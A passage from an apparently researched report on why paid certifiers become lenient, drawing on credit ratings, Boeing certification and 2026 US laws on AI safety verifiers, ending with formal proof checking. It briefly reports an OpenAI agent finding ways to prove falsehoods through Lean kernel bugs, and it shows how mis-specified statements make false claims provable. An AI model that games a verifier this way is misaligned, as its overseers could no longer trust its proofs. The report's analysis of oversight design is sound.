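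Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change in S&P's ratings. The change was also concentrated among valuable clients, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please them. But Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings only with each other, which cannot show which agency was right. S&P may have been too strict before 1974 because it had too little information. An issuer that pays for a rating has more dealings with the agency and may share more with it. This explanation has some support, because agencies that adopted issuer-pays became better at predicting defaults relative to those that investors still paid.

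Both explanations could be partly true, since an agency could learn more from paying clients and also favour them. Either way, the effect was small, and it appeared in a market where products were simple and two agencies with established reputations dominated.

Returning to the older arrangement, in which investors pay for ratings, would not remove every conflict of interest. Investors who own a bond do not want it downgraded and may press the agency they pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that clients' holdings bias investor-paid ratings, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors.

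### The growth of Fitch

Legislators have often hoped that more competition would make rating agencies more careful. The expansion of Fitch, the third-largest agency, let researchers test this. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could test whether S&P and Moody's changed more where they faced more competition.

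The two older agencies' ratings were worse where Fitch had a larger market share. They were higher and corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated above it where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

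Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries that were improving or in which default was hard to predict. They found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Companies' accounts also predicted default as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, so the companies had not become harder to judge. But the result is sensitive to which industry characteristics researchers control for, and Fitch did not choose its markets at random.

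A more likely cause than ratings shopping is that the older agencies, S&P and Moody's, expected lower future profits and so had less reason to protect their reputations. Shopping was probably not the main cause, because both agencies rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did, and an issuer could not easily do without either. This weaker incentive to protect reputations matters for any programme in which an authority licenses many certifiers and hopes that competition will keep them honest.

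In 2006 Congress made it easier for new credit rating agencies to gain official recognition, hoping that competition would improve ratings. There are now ten recognised agencies. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of about 30,000 ratings, which found that the newer agencies tended to rate the same bonds higher than the three large ones did. A new agency has no track record, so giving higher ratings is one of the few ways it can attract issuers.

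### Inflated ratings without new fees

Lucas, who worked at Moody's and as an analyst at the bank UBS, argues that taking issuers' fees away would not make ratings accurate. He cites what happened when the fees disappeared on their own. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 but almost none after the end of 2007. S&P then had no new subprime business to win and a damaged reputation to repair.

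S&P's ratings nevertheless stayed too high. In April 2008, UBS analysts predicted that 292 bonds in a widely followed group would lose at least part of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, the analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, 39 of which S&P rated investment grade. All 257 did lose everything. Lucas takes these forecasts from UBS, his former employer, but market prices also pointed to heavy losses. In April, insuring bonds originally rated at the lowest investment grade cost between 85% and 94% of their face value.

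Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. He rejects the idea that they feared losing other work from the same banks, since the banks had given up on subprime lending and many companies needed an S&P rating anyway. But S&P could have delayed downgrades for other reasons, since each one meant admitting that an earlier rating had been wrong and might have encouraged investors to sue. A certifier may therefore defend a bad certificate long after the client has stopped paying.

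Lucas's evidence is therefore good against the claim that ratings would become accurate as soon as issuers stopped paying, but it is weak evidence of how an agency would perform after ten years of working for someone other than issuers. Lucas thinks issuer-pays caused the lack of skill, because for decades S&P could make money without being good at judging credit. This puts him closer to the critics of issuer-pays than his title suggests.

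One proposal would require rating agencies to get at least half of their combined ratings and research income from selling research to investors. They now earn about 20 times as much from issuers' rating fees as from research sales. Nobody has tried this requirement, so there is no evidence on whether it would work.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

After the financial crisis, Congress considered a reform much like the one in Gujarat. Senator Al Franken proposed that an independent body assign agencies to rate complex bonds, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required a study of the proposal instead of enacting it. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then had to set up an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better.

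That condition allowed the SEC to avoid setting up an assignment system. Its December 2012 report discussed three options, which the law firm Orrick lists as an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing data, and new ways to pay the agencies. The report recommended a roundtable as the next step, and the SEC never set up an assignment system, so the American experience provides no evidence that assignment fails. One reasonable objection to assignment is that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work and a fixed fee might just cut costs, as Lucas predicts. The designers of the Gujarat scheme dealt with the same danger by back-checking the auditors and paying them for accuracy.

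The two milder alternatives had already been tried in some form. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the three large agencies to charge for their first review of a mortgage bond, whether or not the issuer then chose them. Bolton and colleagues favour a similar rule, but Lucas points out that an issuer can still avoid a first review by an agency it knows to be strict. In 2010, the SEC required issuers of complex bonds to share their data with agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish competing opinions. According to Lucas, this has probably not produced a single unsolicited rating, because no agency wants to do the work unpaid.

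Dodd-Frank made two large changes. It increased the rating agencies' legal liability (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*), and it required federal agencies to remove their reliance on credit ratings from their rules (UNSW, *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*). The second change should have weakened the demand for inflated ratings that Opp and colleagues describe.

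Dimitrov and colleagues found that agencies rated corporate bonds lower after the law, but no more accurately. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) summarises their figures for 2006 to 2012. The agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20% more often than before and gave nearly twice as many false warnings. Downgrades moved bond and share prices about half as much as before, so investors seem to have learned less from them. An agency that fears blame for missing a default can protect itself by rating too strictly.

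Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, also looked at how prices responded to rating changes, but found that ratings became more informative after the law, with the size of the effect depending on how complex the asset was. The disagreement is hard to settle because the law applied to all the agencies at once, leaving no similar agencies for comparison, and did so just as markets were recovering from a crisis. The change in liability and the loss of legal privileges also took place together, so neither study can show which had the larger effect.

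Penalties for past conduct seem to have done little. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied company loans whose interest rate rises when an agency downgrades the borrower. A downgrade cost the borrower $520,000 a year on the median loan in the sample. Agencies were about 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the downgrade would be one standard deviation more expensive. They were especially reluctant when the client was potentially more profitable.

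Borrowers had already chosen their agencies and signed their loans, so ratings shopping does not easily explain this pattern. Concealment does not easily explain it either, because the pattern also held when a collapse in commodity prices made some borrowers' troubles obvious. The agencies' behaviour stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016, and Herpfer and Maturana found no improvement after S&P and Moody's settled with the government over their mortgage ratings. The settlements were expensive, but the same clients still paid for the ratings.

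### The 2020 aviation law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions respond directly to the approval of MCAS. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate an aircraft's essential controls without a pilot's command, and how that system might fail. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

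The law also gives the FAA a say over who the authorized representatives are and makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with their work. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a representative from contacting the agency. Mike Dostert had complained about such restrictions on contact.

The law left the representatives on the applicant's payroll, so it was almost the opposite of S&P's 1974 change, which changed who paid but left the agency choosing its own analysts.

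There is little evidence so far on whether the law has changed representatives' findings. Respondents to Boeing's 2022 survey disagreed about whether interference had eased. No published study compares the accuracy of findings before and after the law, and a comparison would be difficult because the FAA also began keeping more of the work.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, although the FAA agreed to all of them. One is to update the rule that determines how much of a modified aircraft, such as the MAX, the FAA must examine again. The other is to establish written procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA office that handled pilot training for the MAX. The 12 closed recommendations are evidence that the FAA took the steps it promised, but not that those steps improved its decisions.

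### Who signs off a finished Boeing

The FAA has also changed who issues airworthiness certificates. The FAA approves a design once for every aircraft built to it, while an airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft. The inspector who issues the certificate checks that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. MCAS was part of the approved design, so even an inspector who made no mistakes would have passed aircraft with the dangerous software.

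The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. Boeing and the agency began issuing them in alternating weeks on 29 September 2025, according to the FAA's *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates* (2025). In July 2026, the FAA gave Boeing back the authority for all aircraft of both types. It explained that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from the two sides (Shepardson, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, 2026).

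Having the FAA and Boeing certify aircraft in alternating weeks is a better design than most regulators use. The factory, the aircraft and the standard stayed the same while the certifier changed, so a large gap between the two certifiers' results would have been a clear warning. The FAA was right to count the lack of one in Boeing's favour.

This is weak evidence, however, because Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results and that Boeing's authority depended on them, so its staff had strong reason to be strict. In Gujarat, audit firms reported fairly honestly where they expected back-checks, but the same firms reported falsely where they did not. One would expect both an honest certifier and a lenient one that wanted to pass to behave well during a trial period.

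Each aircraft was certified only once, so the two sides also inspected different aircraft, which makes small differences between them hard to detect. Suppose each side checked 200 aircraft and the FAA found a serious fault in ten. If Boeing's inspectors overlooked half of these faults, they would find about five. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 30% of the time even if both sides were equally strict, so an observer might well call the findings comparable when one side was missing half the faults. The FAA's announcement gave no figures that would let outsiders judge whether this had happened.

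A certification check may also come too late to matter. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate since 2019, so government inspectors, not Boeing's representatives, had cleared the aircraft. This is one case, but it suggests that a public employee at the end of the production line will not necessarily catch what a company employee missed.

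The FAA's case for letting Boeing certify its own jets again rests partly on its administrator Bryan Bedford's expectation that inspectors will spend more time finding defects earlier in the manufacturing process (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). That could well make aircraft safer. But the FAA would also know less about how carefully Boeing does the final check, unless inspectors repeat it on a random sample of aircraft without telling Boeing which ones. Shepardson reports that the FAA will continue its inspections and audits, which could serve this purpose if enough of them are unannounced.

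### Remedies ranked by their evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports them. A remedy near the bottom might still work, because several have never been properly tested.

| Remedy | Best available evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Assign certifiers at random, pay them from a central fund and back-check them | Randomised trial by Duflo and colleagues | Strong for the whole package, in one industry over two years |
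| Back-checks or accuracy pay alone | Timing of changes within the same trial | Moderate |
| Stop the certified firm from paying | S&P's change in 1974, studied by Jiang and colleagues | Moderate that payment matters; weak that ending it would restore accuracy |
| Avoid competition for clients | Fitch's growth, studied by Becker and Milbourn | Moderate to weak |
| Increase liability and fines | Studies of Dodd-Frank and of the settlements | Mixed; agencies became stricter but perhaps no more accurate |
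| Remove legal privileges from certificates | Models; Dodd-Frank did this together with other changes | Weak |
| Let the authority approve a firm's own certifiers and protect their access to it | Staff surveys after the 2020 law | Very weak |
| Have public employees issue the final certificate | Alternating weeks at Boeing | Very weak, and no sign of a benefit |
| Charge upfront fees or share data with rival agencies | Experience since 2008, as described by Lucas | Some evidence that firms can avoid the first and rivals ignore the second |

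Back-checks deserve their high place partly because they both deter false verdicts and measure them, so an authority can learn whether its other reforms are working. Changing who pays only deters them. If Gujarat's regulator had moved the fees to a central fund without repeating any measurements, it would have had no way to tell whether the new reports were more honest or merely different.

Aviation and finance would need a different kind of back-check, because there is often no measurement to repeat. A second engineer reviewing a judgement about how pilots will react can only offer another opinion, and both engineers may share the same mistaken assumption. But Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams at one rating agency shows that a second opinion can be useful. An authority could arrange the same comparison deliberately by giving a random sample of cases to reviewers who do not know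 the first verdict and have nothing to gain from agreeing with it.

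## AI laws and proposals that rely on private verifiers

In 2026, American lawmakers began writing rules for private bodies that check the safety work of AI developers. The main laws and bills let the developer choose and pay its certifier, the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced in Gujarat.

### The licensed-verifier model

Many of the proposals use independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom, a non-profit, describes the version it promotes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In this version, the government decides what safety outcomes it wants, and licensed expert bodies compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers volunteer for the check in return for a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

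The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea of relying on private verifiers to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, argued for a version called "private governance". Fathom turned it into model legislation.

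Verifiers have more reason to be lenient, and so may be easier to capture, under Fathom's voluntary scheme than under Hadfield's compulsory one. A strict verifier can lose clients to rivals under either scheme, but under Fathom's, clients can also give up verification altogether.

The case for IVOs resembles the case for delegating aircraft certification, in that developers understand their systems better than officials do and fixed rules soon go out of date. Supporters also expect competition to produce better standards. The effect of Fitch's growth on credit ratings gives some reason to doubt this, because competing certifiers try to please whoever hires them, and developers hire the IVOs.

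### California and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, as Fox-Sowell reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of IVOs. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating IVOs and suspending or ending their designations. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

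The other law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state from 2029. They may not audit their own work, and they may not take a client if a financial or business tie other than a reasonable audit fee would impair their objectivity.

AB 1405 restricts moves from developer to auditor more than moves from auditor to developer. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not seek a job with the developer during the audit, but they may as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months, but the legislature dropped that rule.

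Licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state accountancy board investigates. If any other auditor breaks the law, the agency can remove them from the register after giving them notice and a chance to correct the violation. The audit report goes to the developer, and neither California law requires anyone to publish it.

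Illinois went further two months earlier. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to make large AI developers hire independent auditors. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028. It covers frontier developers, which train the most capable models, if their revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. A guide from the technology vendor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive them.

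### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut passed its law in May 2026, and its IVO pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly bill analysis, 2026). A separate institute must evaluate the programme and make recommendations. Certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it, according to the Institute for Law and AI.

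Accounts of Virginia's law conflict because the legislature considered two very different measures. A February 2026 version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have had a state agency license IVOs. In a press release after the governor signed the final version in April, Fathom (2026) called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. But the act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only requires a commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The act itself licenses no IVOs, and the commission must examine licensing only if it recommends a framework.

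### Bills in Congress and New York

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their plans are good enough.

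At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

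The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require a yearly check by an outside verifier. The table compares the two bills with California's laws.

| | California's two laws | FRONTIER Act | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use a verifier? | No | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, if they are large |
| Who chooses? | The developer | The developer; IVOs need a licence | The developer; only accredited verifiers from 2029 |
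| Who pays? | The developer may, but not according to the result | The developer; an auditor's fee may not depend on the result | The developer, but not according to the result |
| What conflicts are barred? | Ties that impair objectivity, self-review, recent work for the developer | Financial interests between auditor and developer; IVOs must be independent of the AI industry | Financial stakes in either direction until 2029; accreditation rules afterwards |
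| What is published? | Auditors' registration details | A summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | A summary, which the verifier publishes itself |
| Who can withdraw the verifier's status? | The Government Operations Agency | A new under secretary at the Commerce Department | The state office in charge, under rules due by July 2028 |
| What legal benefit follows? | A court may consider the audit | The sponsors' summary lists none, but ignoring the duty risks fines of up to $1 million a day | None, but ignoring the duty risks fines of up to $3 million |

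The federal bill could displace some state laws. Its sponsors aim to stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic AI risk, and they cite Illinois's law as an example. If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin.

### Who writes the test

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework. New York's bill would have a verifier do much the same. The framework therefore works like a Common Criteria security target, and an honest auditor could give a good report to a developer that had promised very little. New York's bill reduces this problem slightly by having the verifier identify vague parts of the framework and any public statements that contradict the verifier's findings.

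The FRONTIER Act does more, since the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and the IVO would judge whether each one was adequate. But the bill's test is hard to apply. A developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. An IVO would therefore have to estimate the economic and scientific value of a new model, and the chance that it will contribute to dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings predicts that issuers gain most from this kind of shopping when raters' estimates differ widely.

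Fathom argues that its model separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter. The legal texts separate the tester from the standard-setter less clearly. California's IVOs propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for designation, and IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Virginia's abandoned licensing bill went further and asked each applicant to define an acceptable level of risk. An official would still have to approve these choices, but officials who know less than the applicants may struggle to spot a lenient benchmark.

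SB 813 also requires working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have useful knowledge and may object to a rule that favours a rival, but they have less reason to object to one that is easy on all their companies, as the standard for high-security door locks is on lock makers.

### What a certificate is worth in court

An early draft of SB 813 would have made certification much more valuable. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature passed the bill without this liability shield, although the Institute for Law and AI's essay describes the bill as a shield that failed in the legislature. Under the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive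 of" a lawsuit.

The change weakens the demand for lenient certificates but doesn't eliminate it. If a developer faces a 10% chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit and a certificate would cut that to 5%, the certificate is worth $100 million to the developer, even if the verifier barely looked at the system, provided the court doesn't find out. A legal privilege this large could tempt a verifier to sell approvals, as in Opp and colleagues' model of credit ratings.

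California has made its certificates safer by making them less attractive to developers. As a result, fewer developers may volunteer, and the IVOs may be honest but have little work. Illinois avoids this problem by making audits compulsory.

### Insurance instead of hired referees

The Institute for Law and AI objects that verifiers have a financial reason to relax their standards when developers select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has its own capital at stake.

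Insurance would fix a weakness of certification, because an insurer pays when harm happens even if nobody discovers that it was lenient. Suppose a policy covers $500 million, and a careless developer has a 2% chance a year of causing a full claim, compared with 0.5% for a careful one. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for the careful one loses an extra $7.5 million a year on average, so it has good reason to investigate, and no regulator needs to check its honesty.

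Insurance works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than the policy limit or its own capital. If H is the harm for which a developer is liable, K is the most the insurer can pay and q is the yearly chance of the disaster, then

insurer's expected loss = q × min(H, K)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of $100 billion in harm, society's expected loss is $100 million a year. If the insurer can pay only $5 billion, its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it has reason to spend at most that much on prevention. Victims or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage, which insurers could probably cover, but the definition has no upper limit.

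Rare disasters are also hard to price. An insurer might not know whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred, although the fair premium would be ten times higher in the second case. Ten years without a disaster would barely help it tell which, because the chance of that is 99% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher one. Over those years, an insurer that assumed the lower risk would have won customers and reported steady profits.

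Developers could also shop around for the cheapest insurance. If three insurers make unbiased estimates of a yearly loss that is really $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, the lowest estimate will average about $6.6 million. Experienced insurers know this and raise their prices, but they need claims data to judge by how much. AIG, an American insurance group, risked its own capital on the protection it sold on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and still needed a government rescue in 2008.

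Mandatory insurance therefore seems well suited to harms that are common enough to produce claims, such as fraud or faulty advice, as long as courts hold developers liable for them. It is a poor replacement for verifiers of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would assess. Insurance and verification could work together if the insurer chose the verifier. The developer would still pay for verification indirectly through its premium, but the verifier's client would be the insurer, which would lose money from a false pass.

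### The case for privately paid auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for private auditors. It argues that many safety details are rightly confidential, so publishing more information cannot replace an expert who has seen the evidence. It also argues that governments lack the capacity to do all the auditing themselves.

To reduce the risk of capture, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, and standard terms of engagement that would make it harder for a developer to shop for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Institute for Law and AI takes a similar position on this point.

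Baghai and Becker found inflated ratings in India despite its disclosure rules for rating agencies, but the researchers could not have measured the inflation without those rules. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report their funding and revenue, which might allow a similar study of AI verifiers.

Neither California's laws nor New York's bill limits how much of a verifier's income may come from one developer. This could matter a great deal, because few companies are large enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold. If three verifiers each served two developers that paid equal fees, each verifier would get half its verification income from a single client. A specialist could not meet a 10% cap under those conditions. To impose one, lawmakers would have to either pay verifiers from a common fund or accept firms with other lines of business, which might be tempted to sell consulting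 to the developers they verify.

Fathom's finances are less of a concern because it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers. Its article cites growing support from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a point in the model's favour. That support could mean that the companies want credible scrutiny, or that they would rather choose their own verifiers than face a regulator they can't choose. As with Olney's letter about the railroads, the industry's approval is only weak evidence of what it expects.

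Auditors' dependence on developers for information may be harder to fix than their dependence on them for fees. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to unredacted records and staff, but would also let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying. These restrictions may be necessary to protect secrets, but they could leave a later reviewer with little to check.

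### How the clauses compare with the evidence

No IVO has yet assessed a developer under these laws, so the only evidence on whether IVOs will be captured comes from how similar rules have worked elsewhere.

| Clause | Where it appears | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fee may not depend on the result | California, FRONTIER Act, New York bill | Weak: under a similar rule for ratings, issuers could avoid agencies they knew to be strict |
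| An authority can withdraw the verifier's status | California, FRONTIER Act, New York bill | Weak: Gujarat could strike off auditors, and many still reported falsely |
| The report goes straight to the government | FRONTIER Act | Weak: Gujarat's regulator received the false reports too |
| The verifier's staff may report misconduct without punishment | California | Very weak: aviation surveys found continuing fear after similar protections |
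| An IVO loses its licence if a verified model proves too risky | FRONTIER Act | Mixed: after Dodd-Frank raised liability, rating agencies became stricter but perhaps no more accurate |
| The verifier reports its sources of income | FRONTIER Act | Moderate for detecting bias, as in India, but not for preventing it |
| A public or outside body reviews the verifiers | FRONTIER Act, Connecticut | Potentially strong, if the reviewers repeat some of the work |
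| A neutral party assigns and pays the verifier | None of the laws and bills in this table | Strong, but only as part of Gujarat's whole package |

The most popular clauses in these laws and proposals have some of the weakest evidence. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive for leniency, but a verifier that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient.

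The FRONTIER Act's rule on losing a licence is stronger, because whether a verifier keeps its licence depends on how the models turn out. An IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a reason to look hard for faults, but also to list every weakness it can think of. Reports full of minor warnings would protect the IVO and make serious warnings harder to notice.

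The provisions for reviewing verifiers are the most promising, though their value depends on the method of review. The federal bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on IVOs' independence from the industry. If its staff only read conflict-of-interest policies and interviewed executives, they might find nothing wrong with a verifier that consistently favoured its clients. They would learn more from back-checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of American company audits. This body could do the back-checks for AI.

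AI assessments would be partly suited to back-checks. A second team can rerun a test of a model's behaviour if the developer keeps a copy of the version that the first team tested. Without that copy, the second team might test a different version. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A judgement about whether managers take safety seriously is harder to repeat. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence for their results for ten years, which would help a reviewer, although a careless or lenient auditor's file may omit the most important facts.

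Connecticut has the best early chance to test the stronger remedies. Its pilot is small and has not begun, and the law already provides for an evaluation. If the state randomly assigned its approved verifiers to volunteers and rechecked some of the assessments, it could begin to measure how much verifiers disagree. Five verifiers would probably handle too few cases to reveal a small bias, but they might reveal a large one.

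## Accrediting proof checkers, specifications and world models

A verifier working under the new AI laws will rely mainly on records, interviews and tests, which can reveal faults in an AI system but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a mathematical guarantee of safety. It would have three components:

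- a formal specification, which states mathematically what effects are acceptable
- a world model, which predicts what would happen if the AI system took a given action
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right

This verifier is software, unlike the organisations called verifiers in AI laws. If a full proof is infeasible, it might establish an upper limit on the probability of failure.

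One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification could list the forbidden sequences. Its world model would describe how the machine turns an order into DNA, and perhaps whether a customer could join harmless-looking fragments into something dangerous. The proof would cover every order a customer could place.

No organization yet accredits proof checkers, specifications or world models for general-purpose AI. The best evidence on whether developers could capture such accreditors therefore comes from aviation, credit ratings and computer security.

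### Proofs that anyone can check again

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. In Lean, a popular proof assistant, a core program called the kernel must accept every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of the system. A developer, a certifier paid by the developer and a hostile competitor should all get the same result when they run it on the same file.

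Anyone with the file could expose a certifier who approved an invalid proof, whereas a rating analyst who inflated a grade could later blame the housing market. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect the checker too. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a proof checker.

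Proof checkers can accept false proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof, because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a later version of Lean fixed three more flaws that AI testing had found, and an OpenAI agent had found two ways to prove a falsehood using one of them.

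Specialists disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura replied that the false proof needed two separate bugs, so independent checking still works if people use current versions. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when the judgements have a common origin, as with the 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips.

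Getting an invalid proof past Lean has become harder since then. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes a single command that checks a proof with several kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of consistency. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's checking rules, but not in the software that compiles and runs it. Con-leche checks Lean's entire main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

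*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers for Lean. A developer with a bad proof could in theory try them all and report only the one that accepted it, much as issuers shop for ratings. An accreditor could prevent this by naming several checkers in advance and requiring a proof to pass the current version of each. Each extra checker would then reduce the chance of a false pass, rather than increase it as it would if developers could choose which checker to report.

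People may not repeat a check even when they can. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis attracted many volunteers in November 2026. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports that one of them ran nanoda on nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error. Less famous results get less attention. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that in many cases nobody had systematically run the recommended tests.

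A certificate for an industrial control system would probably attract even fewer volunteers, and the developer might keep the proof secret because it revealed how the system worked. The accreditor should therefore run every proof itself. This is one of the few back-checks that take little enough work to apply to every certificate.

### Specifications that leave out the hard part

A proof checker cannot tell whether a specification matches what the public wants. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reduces human review to two questions, whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement proved is the intended one. A developer has much more room to influence the answer to the second.

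*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a small example of how a valid proof can mislead. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 3² × 5 = 45. When the tool translated the claim into Lean, it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

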